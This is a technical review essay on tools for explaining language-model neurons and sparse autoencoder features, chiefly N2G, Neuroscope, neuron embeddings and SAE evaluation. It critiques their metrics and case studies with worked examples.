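DeepDecipher calculates the similarity between two graphs as the "two-way maximum proportion of overlapping nodes". This apparently means dividing the number of shared tokens by the size of each graph and taking the higher result. If so, a graph with one token gets a perfect score against any graph that contains that token, however large. This would be useful for finding neurons whose behaviour is a subset of another's, but it would be a poor test of whether two neurons are alike.

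The paper includes three small case studies of solu-6l-pile. In the first, a search for "hola" finds no neurons and a search for "hello" finds seven. Garde and colleagues connect this with the training data, which they say was filtered for English.

A simpler explanation is that the search accepts only a single token, so no graph can contain "hola" if the model splits it into two pieces. Another is that "hola" is presumably much rarer than "hello" in mostly English text. The earlier results for "the", "he", "she" and "dream" suggest that the number of matches largely depends on how common a word is, and "morose", a rare English word, also finds no neurons.

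The longer paper by Foote and colleagues also shows that neurons in this model do respond to other languages. One neuron's graph contains a Dutch phrase and a Swedish phrase. A fair comparison of Spanish with English would need many word pairs in which both words are single tokens and equally common in the training data.

The second case study counts the neurons that respond to emotion words and finds 20 for "love", 9 for "happy", 5 for "sad" and 3 for "hate". Garde and colleagues present these counts as a proxy for the model's emotional specificity and say the counts support benchmarks of emotional intelligence. This overinterprets the counts, since a neuron can respond to "love" because of a common phrase like "I'd love to" without representing any emotion. The counts also have the same problem with word frequency.

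The third case study is better evidence because it uses the context in the graphs. Eight neurons respond to "apple". Their graphs suggest that five respond to the company and two to the fruit, while one is ambiguous.

Capital letters could explain part of this. The search converts tokens to lower case, which combines "Apple" and "apple", but the model treats them as different tokens. A neuron could appear to respond to the company when it only responds to the capitalised word. Sentences such as "Apple trees need pruning" and "i bought apple shares" would test whether the neuron responds to the meaning or the capital letter.

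### Are the tools still in use?

It's unclear whether anyone still maintains either tool. In September 2025, the project page by Foote and colleagues still ended with "Work in progress". In June 2024, DeepDecipher's code page still marked its public API as "TBD" in one place, and its long list of ideas for future data included which neurons most influence one another. Gerstner and Schütze leave DeepDecipher out of their 2026 overview of neuron analysis tools and note that Neuroscope doesn't cover newer models.

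Neuronpedia is the most active alternative. In November 2026, it offered search over more than 50 million features and other vectors from dozens of models. Users can search the text of explanations, or enter their own text and see what it activates. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* links to a tool that lets users search for autoencoder features with a pattern language for tokens, which is closer to N2G's search.

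*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025), by Neuronpedia creator Johnny Lin, describes a search that runs the user's text through the model and lists the most active features for each token. It covers only one set of features at a time, such as those from a single layer. Unlike a neuron graph, the results don't show which earlier tokens a feature needs to activate. But the search measures activations directly, so it doesn't depend on which words occurred in ten examples. It would work for "hola" even if the model splits the word into pieces.

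Lin used this search to look for a feature that responds to words beginning with "z". He entered several such words, found a promising feature, and used the API to test it on 427 such words from a Scrabble list. All 427 activated it, but he reports no test on words beginning with other letters.

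## Behaviour that the strongest examples leave out

Neuroscope keeps 20 texts per neuron out of about 2 million, and N2G builds each graph from only half of them. In the longer paper, Foote and colleagues say they were inspired by the idea that one can understand a neuron's role by examining the cases where its activation is high. In their workshop paper, they list the exclusion of weaker activations as one limitation.

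Looking only at a neuron's strongest examples does no harm if they are typical. But the neuron may have rare or weak responses that these examples leave out, and the examples found may depend on which texts someone searched. The neuron may also respond to something being absent, which activating examples can't show.

### Separate parts, separate meanings?

One published graph has three disconnected parts. One matches variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", another matches the English phrase "a fun, over the top", and the third matches the Swedish phrase "kollegers berättigade". Foote and colleagues see these as three clearly distinct behaviours and say that polysemanticity often appears as disconnected parts like these. They suggest that this separation could make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret, but say that testing this would take more experiments.

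A split like this may not reflect separate behaviours, because N2G's drawing joins two patterns only if they have the same token at the same depth, whatever the tokens mean. If a neuron activates on the name of any drink in any context, its graph would show "wine", "tea" and "beer" as separate nodes, even though "drinks" would describe the neuron well. Unrelated patterns can also be joined, as "glass of wine" and "Bank of England" would be through "of".

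Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to things with no shared meaning, such as dice and poetry. They admit that this distinction is subjective for now. A graph with several parts could belong to either kind of neuron.

The three-language neuron might be a bit of both. The Dutch phrase means roughly "the ... concerned" and the Swedish one "colleagues' legitimate". Both sound like parliamentary debate, and the Pile includes the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. These two parts could therefore be one response to official European prose, while the English phrase, "a fun, over the top", sounds more like a film review. But specific words passed the importance test, which suggests the neuron responds to something narrower than a general style. Running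 it on more of the proceedings would help to settle this. If it is active on many different sentences in both languages, the Dutch and Swedish parts are probably one response.

### Meanings that never reach the top

The strongest examples for that neuron include all three phrases, but Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose strongest examples leave out most of its behaviour. This neuron, in layer 1 of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, activates on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in 16 of the top 20 examples from a search of 10 billion tokens of the Pile, its activation peaked on "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty).

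N2G would probably score well on this neuron. A random split puts about eight of the 16 German examples in each half, so both the graph and most of the test texts would contain the German pattern. But the explanation would be nearly useless, because it would leave out almost everything else that activates the neuron.

Searching more text can make this worse if the list stays the same length. The pattern that produces the highest activations will occur more times in a larger corpus, and its examples will push those of other patterns off the list.

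A phrase can also matter in a model without ranking among any neuron's strongest examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe three neurons in the same layer that all activate on "social security". Each also activates on many other inputs, some more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the team observed.

In a made-up example, three neurons each have a maximum activation of 10, each on a different phrase, and an activation of 4 on "social security". Their activations on "social security" sum to 12, while a phrase that activates only one of them gives at most 10, so later layers can recognise "social security" from the sum. But 4 is less than half of each neuron's maximum, so none of the three graphs would include the phrase.

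N2G's F1 was highest in the first layers, where Foote and colleagues say the graphs capture neurons' behaviour well. Gurnee and colleagues find signs that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest, which may complicate this result. Both findings could be right if early neurons have many narrow responses but their strongest examples contain only one or two of them. The evidence for superposition is indirect, since it comes from the sizes of the neurons' weights and biases. It also comes from ordinary models, and the SoLU model Foote and colleagues used may have fewer polysemantic neurons.

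### Sorting examples with neuron embeddings

A year after N2G, Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, proposed a way to sort a neuron's examples by what the neuron responds to in each one. A neuron's weighted sum is a single number, so two texts can produce the same activation for completely different reasons. Foote keeps the products that make up the sum separate:

e = h ⊙ w

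Here h is the vector that the neuron receives at the activating token, w is its list of input weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two entry by entry. The result, e, is the neuron embedding of that example. The distance between two examples is

d = 1 − cos(e₁, e₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

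Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, 1, 0) and three texts give it these inputs:

| Text | Input h | Embedding e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 4) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| B | (3, 0, −4) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| C | (0, 6, 4) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |

The three sums are equal, so the activations don't distinguish the texts. The embeddings show that the neuron responds to the same thing in A and B (a distance of 0) and to something else in C (a distance of 1 from both). Comparing the inputs directly would be misleading, because the third entry, which doesn't affect the neuron, makes A closer to C (0.56) than to B (1.28).

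Foote then uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with each example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. Merging stops when the closest remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart. The order of the merges also shows which clusters are similar, which helps distinguish related facets from unrelated meanings.

Foote tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using 10,000 texts from OpenWebText. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 examples with at least 75% of the maximum activation recorded on Neuroscope. Foote took the first 100 that qualified because the strongest 100 would have been less varied. The basic version of the process took a few hours on one GPU.

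One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, including two that concerned numbers of events and were close together in the hierarchy. Foote reports that neurons in this model quite commonly have several related but distinct behaviours. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, these neurons would be faceted.

Across all neurons, the median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Some gap is expected, because the procedure merges clusters that are less than 0.5 apart. Clustering the raw inputs without the weights gave a smaller gap, with distances of 0.31 and 0.63, so including the weights makes the clusters tighter and moves them farther apart. This doesn't show that people would recognise the clusters as separate meanings. For that, Foote relies on case studies and an anecdotal impression that the embeddings lead to fewer errors.

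Another neuron had two behaviours, and examples of one outnumbered examples of the other by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read a dozen examples would very likely see only the common behaviour and conclude that the neuron was monosemantic.

Foote's website for browsing the clusters already uses N2G's method to mark the important tokens. Building a separate graph for each cluster would give rare behaviours their own graphs and keep unrelated patterns from merging just because they share a word like "of". But every example would still have at least 75% of the maximum activation, so the graphs would miss weaker responses, such as those to "social security" in the example above.

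### Splitting an explanation into several meanings

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, separate a neuron's meanings by splitting up a written explanation. Their system divides the work among four agents:

1. A hypothesis agent reads texts with high activations and writes a broad description that includes every plausible cue.
2. A decomposition agent breaks this description into single conditions that can each be tested.
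3. A clustering agent turns the conditions into vectors and groups those with similar meanings.
4. A refinement agent takes an explanation for each group, checks how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and rewrites it in light of the earlier attempts and their scores.

The score measures the correlation between predicted and true activations on text the system hasn't used before. Liu, Miao and colleagues took their texts from chatbot conversations and web pages and tested four layers in each of three models. The table gives the lowest and highest layer averages.

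| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Refinement improved the score in all 12 layers, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen. In a sample of 20 Llama neurons, the improvement levelled off after about five rounds. The explanations remain rough, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activations.

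Both versions of the system in the table use the same groups of meanings, so the comparison tests the rewriting but not the splitting. It can't show whether a typical Llama neuron has about five meanings. That number depends on how many cues the first agent mentions and how finely the third agent groups them. For example, a neuron for knives, forks and spoons could count as having three meanings or one.

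NeuronScope can also miss rare meanings more easily than Foote's method. If 98 examples show one behaviour and two show another, neuron embeddings will separate the behaviours as long as the neuron's inputs differ enough. In NeuronScope, the hypothesis agent has to detect the two unusual texts and mention them. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the quality and diversity of the activating texts. Running several agents on every neuron also takes more computation than writing a single explanation.

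### Different texts, different patterns

The choice of corpus can change an interpretation completely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer. They call each position in this vector a neuron, although these are not MLP neurons.

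In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 are about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they are historical statements that begin with a date. In the novels, they describe characters pulling out things like a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who searched only one collection would have reached a clear interpretation and been confident in it.

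To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets that came from neurons, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets. The patterns often changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful. A random direction combines all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, so there is no particular reason to expect it to represent anything in BERT. Yet both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the 33 sets. A clear pattern in a unit's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the unit to represent that pattern.

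Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so its most extreme sentences differ from those in other collections. A simple classifier could distinguish most of the collections with high accuracy.
- Sentences with similar meanings are close together in that space. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common.
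- People sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction, while another reported 1.6.

They also found some consistent meanings by looking at the whole range of activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. This is still far more than chance would produce, but it means that fewer than one in ten of the trends in any single collection held in all four.

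The BERT result may not apply fully to N2G's neurons. These are MLP neurons, and each passes through an activation function, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. The numbers in BERT's final vector do not pass through one, so Gurnee and colleagues find it unsurprising that those numbers are polysemantic. In their test on two-word phrases such as "social security", single MLP neurons were better detectors than random combinations of neurons. But the neuron with 16 German examples shows that MLP neurons' top examples can be misleading too.

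*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results may avoid the illusion. It studies only neurons that promote one particular next token, which may behave more consistently than others. Its texts also come from the Pile, and each set of prompts draws on at least two of the Pile's sources. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a direct test for the illusion. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

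The strongest examples can all come from one source even when the dataset mixes several. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of collections, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so the top ten from the pooled collections would all come from one of them. Neuroscope's lists for N2G's model have the same weakness, because each neuron has one list for the entire Pile.

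A better approach would be to keep a separate list for each source, build a graph from one list, and test it on another. However, N2G defines firing relative to the neuron's overall maximum, so a source where the neuron never reaches half of that maximum would have no firings to predict.

### How many examples would be enough?

Some of these gaps would close if N2G simply used more examples. Take the neuron whose behaviours occur in a ratio of 50 to 1, and suppose that N2G received a random sample of its strong activations. The probability that a sample of n examples contains no rare ones is

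(50/51)ⁿ

This is 82% for ten examples, 14% for 100, and 5% for 150. If the time per example stayed the same, using 150 examples for each neuron in the six-layer model would take 30 days instead of two on one T4. Clustering the 150 examples first and building graphs from a few in each cluster would take less time, because a neuron embedding needs only one run of the model.

A longer list helps much less with weak responses. Suppose a neuron's main pattern occurs 50,000 times in the corpus with activations between 8 and 10, and another common pattern produces an activation of 4. The weaker pattern would reach the list only after all 50,000 examples of the main one. Ten random texts from each of five activation bands would probably include it. N2G would then have to store activations below half the maximum, and the test would have to measure how well the graph predicts them.

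Very rare responses are harder to rule out. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond only to French text, but stress that this is extremely difficult to prove. They recommend looking at a neuron's strongest examples in text collections that should contain little French, where responses to French won't crowd out any others.

They also warn against relying on summary scores. One of their neurons had an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations across all text. The rest were on section titles. The F1 was high because it came from comparing paper titles with randomly chosen text, in which section titles are rare.

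More examples may reveal a link between two of a neuron's behaviours that seemed unrelated, but someone still has to decide whether the link counts as a shared meaning, and so whether the neuron is faceted or polysemantic.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

A longer list of activating examples also won't help with suppressors like "not" in the earlier example, which seldom occur in them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this problem in image models. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept lowers the activation:

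a(input with the concept) < a(same input without it)

For a concept to suppress a neuron, the network needs a negative weight to that neuron from an earlier one that detects the concept. The neuron also needs a source of positive activation, such as a second concept, because otherwise there would be no activation to suppress.

Here is an invented example from language. Suppose a neuron computes

a = ReLU(8B − 7F)

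where B is 1 on the token "bass" and 0 elsewhere, and F is 1 if the earlier text is about fishing.

| Token and text | Value before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "bass", not about fishing | 8 | 8 |
| "bass", about fishing | 1 | 1 |
| another token, not about fishing | 0 | 0 |
| another token, about fishing | −7 | 0 |

If a neuron fires on "bass" except in texts about fishing, its strongest examples would all contain "bass" in other contexts. Most would probably be about music, so a reader could easily conclude that the neuron detects musical bass. N2G would avoid this mistake, because masking the musical words wouldn't change the activation. But masking only removes words that are present, so it can't reveal that a fishing context stops the neuron from firing. The graph would have a single node, "bass", and would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on "bass" in texts about fishing.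 A neuron that fires on "bass" in any context would have the same graph.

Hesse and colleagues tested for this effect in three image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted a small patch into a random corner. They compared random patches with patches that activate the unit most or least. The table gives the average activation after the patch was added.

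| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches reduced the activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. In ResNet-50, the reductions were 83% and 11%. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, the only transformer of the three. Hesse and colleagues also noticed that, in ResNet-50, the least activating patches for a unit important for one category often came from a closely related category. For example, patches showing a Leonberger suppressed a unit important for recognising Border Collies.

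The definition is broad, since it covers anything that lowers a neuron's activation, and most neurons have some negative weights. Hesse and colleagues also chose the patches because they produced low activations. The experiment therefore shows that strong suppression exists and carries over to new images, but not how much the models' decisions depend on it.

Their experiment with pictures of skin lesions is more convincing on this point. They trained a classifier on data in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. An existing correction discouraged the classifier from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. But when the team put patches next to malignant lesions, the corrected classifier recognised only 17% of these lesions, apparently because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Discouraging this as well raised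 the figure to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a classifier trained on unbiased data.

All of these experiments used images, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. They propose two changes to existing methods. The first is to apply saliency methods to inputs from other categories, where the suppressing concept is more likely to be present, and look for negative scores. The second is to search for the inputs that give a neuron its lowest value before the activation function, because ReLU turns all negative values into 0. In the "bass" example, every token other than "bass" has an activation of 0, but their values before ReLU are −7 in texts about fishing and 0 in others.

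N2G could use a version of the first idea. A program would search a large corpus for places where the graph predicts that the neuron will fire but the neuron is nearly inactive, and then mask the earlier tokens one at a time. If masking "fishing" raises the activation on "bass" from 1 to 8, "fishing" was suppressing the neuron. The usual importance formula works badly here because it divides by the original activation, which may be 0, so the plain difference, 8 − 1 = 7, would work better.

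If several words in the text point to fishing, masking any one of them may have no effect. In that case, one could look for words that are common in texts where the neuron is inactive but not in texts where it fires. N2G would also need a new kind of node that cancels a prediction when a certain word is present.

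## Token graphs for sparse autoencoder features

Some of the gaps in neuron graphs, such as the missing "social security", come from explaining neurons one at a time. After 2023, much of the field switched from explaining neurons to explaining sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

### From neurons to features

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It takes the vector that the model holds at one token, represents it with a few active features out of a very large set, and rebuilds the vector from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version as

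z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder, which turns the model's vector x into a list z with one activation per feature. The second is the decoder, which gives every feature its own direction, multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get x̂, the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

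This helps with superposition. For example, three neurons might each have an activation of 4 on "social security" and respond more strongly to other phrases. An SAE with one feature per neuron would need all three features for "social security", with activations that add up to 12. Suppose the SAE also has a fourth feature, whose direction has length 1 and points equally along all three neurons. That feature can rebuild the same vector with a single activation of 6.9. The penalty is therefore lower when "social security" has its own feature, so training pushes the SAE towards learning one. N2G could then build a graph for that feature from texts that contain the phrase.

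*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of SAEs on language models to two papers from 2023. SAE features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they aren't parts of the language model, and retraining the SAE can produce different ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study in which only about 30% of features recurred when the same SAE was retrained with a different random seed.

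Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with a TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimise the error. The team trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and one with 16 million features on GPT-4. They needed a way to tell which SAEs had features that people could explain.

### OpenAI's simplified N2G

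OpenAI already had a method for scoring explanations, in which GPT-4 reads an explanation and predicts the activation on each token. Gao and colleagues object that its scores depend too much on recall. They describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" got a high score, even though it is far too broad. They add that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, because the features become rarer and more specific.

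Measuring precision would expose the error, but doing so with GPT-4 takes a lot of compute. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, GPT-4 must process a million tokens to find 100 places where the explanation predicts an activation for a single feature. A trie can search a million tokens with almost no compute. Gao and colleagues therefore chose N2G, which they say takes much less compute but is substantially less expressive.

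Their version leaves out much of the original and builds each graph as follows:

1. Take a random sample of up to 16 texts in which the feature has any activation above zero.
2. Prune each text as in the original version, keeping at least half of the activation.
3. Mask each remaining position with a padding token, and make it a wildcard (an ignore node) if the feature doesn't need the original token.
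4. Add a padding token at the start and check whether this matters, to find out if the feature depends on position in the text.

The fourth step, a position check, is new. Cutting a text moves the active token towards the beginning, which can itself change the activation. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found one feature that is active on about 40% of tokens, with stronger activations later in the text, and another that is active on about 35%, with stronger activations earlier. Without the check, N2G could attribute an activation to a word when it was caused by the token being near the start.

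Random sampling is a bigger change because it includes the weak activations that Foote and colleagues left out. This makes the test harder and more informative about the whole feature. Gao and colleagues measured recall on up to 16 further activations. For precision, they apparently collected passages where the graph predicts an activation and checked whether the feature was active.

Gao and colleagues used texts that were all 64 tokens long. This reduces the computation needed for pruning, but no graph can include a cue from farther back, and they acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

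### Which autoencoders were easiest to explain

Gao and colleagues show two features from opposite ends of the range. One has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and its examples seem to concern pranks and puns. The other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, and its examples are mostly digits in dates, times and serial numbers. Listing exact tokens works poorly for these because the next number will usually be different.

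Recall is measured on only 16 activations, so the score for a single feature is imprecise. If each activation counts once, the standard error on a recall of 0.56 is about 0.12. Averages over many features are more reliable, and Gao and colleagues used them to compare SAEs.

Graphs for TopK SAE features had a higher F1 than graphs for features from ReLU SAEs with the same number of features and a similar number active per token. Their recall was more than 1.5 times as high, while their precision was slightly lower (more than 0.9 times as high). Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations.

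This is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how many weak activations each SAE sets to zero. Suppose a ReLU feature is strongly active on 60 tokens that fit a pattern and weakly active on 40 that don't. A graph of the pattern has a recall of 0.6. If TopK sets the 40 weak activations to zero, the same graph has a recall of 1, even though the strong activations haven't changed. Precision could fall for the same reason. If a graph predicts an activation on a "stop" in slightly the wrong context, a weak ReLU activation makes the prediction correct, while a zero from TopK makes it a false positive. Counting only strong activations, as Foote and colleagues did, might have made the two kinds of SAE score more alike.

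Graphs were generally most accurate for SAEs with many features and few active at once. If k of an SAE's n features are active on each token, the average feature is active on k/n of all tokens, or about 0.1% when k is 32 and n is 32,768. Rarer activations normally make high precision harder to reach, so how often features are active probably doesn't explain the better scores of larger, sparser SAEs.

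One SAE scored misleadingly well because its features were active so often. It had 2,048 features with 512 active at once, so the average feature was active on a quarter of all tokens. For such a feature, a graph that predicts an activation on every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, and its precision would be higher for the many features that were much denser than average. Gao and colleagues attribute the result to their scoring, which only counts whether a feature is active or not.

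### Putting the graphs back into the model

To take activation strengths into account as well, Gao and colleagues tested whether the graphs could replace the features inside GPT-2 small. At each token, every graph predicts its feature's activation. The SAE's decoder turns these predictions into a vector, which replaces the model's own vector at layer 8. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the increase in loss measures how much worse it predicts the next token.

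The values stored in a graph first need to be on the right scale. Let s be the graph's value at a token and a the feature's true activation. Gao and colleagues multiply s by

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

where E is the average over a training set of tokens. This is the c that minimises the average squared error, E[(a − cs)²]. (The paper says that the scaling minimises "variance explained", which must be a slip for variance unexplained.) Here is an invented example with six tokens:

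| Token | Graph's value s | True activation a | s × a | s² | Scaled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 10 and the squares to 2.5, so c = 10 / 2.5 = 4. Scaling reduces the total squared error from 47.5 to 25. It can't help with token 5, which the graph missed, because 0 stays 0 at any scale.

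False alarms shrink all of a graph's predictions. With ten more tokens where s is 1 and a is 0, the squares would add up to 12.5 and c would fall to 0.8, so the prediction for token 1 would drop from 4 to 0.8. If a graph stores the same value on every path, its scaled prediction equals its precision times the average activation on its correct matches. Such a graph with a precision of 0.06 would contribute only 6% of the right amount, and the model would run almost as if the feature didn't exist. Missed activations also raise the loss, especially for features that are active often. The test thus weighs precision and recall by how much they affect the model's loss, so it doesn't need a separate formula to combine them.

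A common baseline for the loss is to replace the model's vectors with zeros, but this damages the model so much that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. By this measure, the SAE with 16 million features preserves 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, even though GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Gao and colleagues compared the graphs with a baseline of bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. This baseline presumably gives the model a vector that depends only on the current token and the one before it. The graphs did better, and larger, sparser SAEs did best. So the graphs as a whole capture something GPT-2 uses beyond the last two tokens.

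The bigram baseline is still easy to beat. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared GPT-2 small's vectors with those it produces when given only the last few tokens. Three tokens were generally enough for an adequate approximation at every layer, so graphs that only listed common three-word phrases might beat the baseline too. The result is also weak evidence about any single graph, since good graphs for some features can make up for useless ones for others.

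### Do the scores reward shallow features?

N2G gives its best scores to features that depend on a few exact tokens, so anyone who uses it to choose between SAEs may pick the one with the most superficial features.

In the extreme case, an SAE would have one feature for each token in the vocabulary. Every graph would be a single node with perfect precision and recall, but the SAE would reveal nothing about how the model processes text. This SAE would fail the reconstruction test, because its features would carry even less information than bigrams. But an SAE whose features stood for common short phrases could do well on both tests.

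Dooms and Wilhelm examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35% to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly reconstruct common bigrams. They think this happens because some short phrases are more than a million times as common as others in the training data, so an SAE can reduce its error most by learning the common ones. At layer 8, most features responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common phrases of up to six tokens. The features that responded to none of these phrases seemed more interesting.

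They also found that features in larger SAEs respond to fewer tokens each. Larger SAEs may therefore be easier for N2G to explain because more of their features just detect particular tokens. Another possible reason is that each feature has a single clear meaning. Both could be true, and N2G's scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether any single feature could detect a known property, such as positive sentiment, in 61 labelled datasets, and whether switching off a feature changed only a few of the model's predictions. Letting more features be active at once generally made the N2G explanations worse but improved both of these results, up to a point. Earlier layers were easier to explain by token patterns, while later layers did better on the other two tests. This gives some reason for concern about choosing an SAE by N2G alone, which would have favoured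 early layers and very few active features.

Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that N2G "is only able to capture very simple patterns". They found features in GPT-4 that respond to the same concept in several languages, and others that respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. A graph that matches exact tokens can hardly cover such features. A low score can therefore mean either that a feature is meaningless or that its meaning is too abstract for a graph.

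A simple feature isn't necessarily a bad one. The model has to represent the current token somehow, and an accurate SAE should show this. Dooms and Wilhelm handle it separately, with a table that holds one vector for each token and adds it to the SAE's output:

x̂ = W_dec z + b + lookup(t)

where t is the current token. The features then only have to represent what the token alone doesn't explain. At the same level of error, these SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE without knowing which it came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The lookup table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ordinary ones, though they warn that the sample is small. N2G would presumably rank these SAEs lower, because it would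 lose its easiest features.

### N2G as a metric in 2026

Researchers still occasionally use N2G. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose features each have one activation per step of a model's written reasoning. They used N2G to find the patterns behind each feature, then had Gemini-3-Pro turn these into labels of three to six words. They also scored the graphs, and each cell below gives precision, recall and F1. A lower sparsity target forces the SAE to use less total activation.

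| Sparsity target | School maths | Exam and olympiad maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.83 / 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.55 / 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.46 / 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.42 / 0.37 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a tight target makes one feature represent several concepts. Gao and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, but Yang and colleagues' SAEs have no more features than the original vector has numbers, so unrelated concepts almost have to share features. The explanation doesn't fit the olympiad column, where F1 rises again at the tightest target.

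The high scores in the top row also need a baseline for comparison. In school maths, 29% of features were active on the average step, so a graph that always predicts an activation would have an F1 of about 0.45 for a typical feature. If features are active less often under a tighter target, precision would fall even with equally good graphs. Every F1 in the table also matches the value calculated from average precision and average recall. This value can be higher than the average of individual F1 scores, which is what Foote and colleagues reported.

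Most comparisons of SAEs now use SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard. It has eight metrics, and for interpretability it uses a language model instead of a graph. The language model describes a feature from its activating examples, then predicts which new texts will activate it. A description can cover a concept in any wording or language, so this method avoids N2G's bias towards exact tokens.

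As sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grow, their features can become easier to describe individually while each covers its concept less completely. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretability score generally rose as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Over the same range, a problem called absorption got worse in every type of SAE they tested, though only slightly in one. For example, a feature for words beginning with "S" might activate on 95% of them and skip an arbitrary 5% because more specific features activate on those instead.

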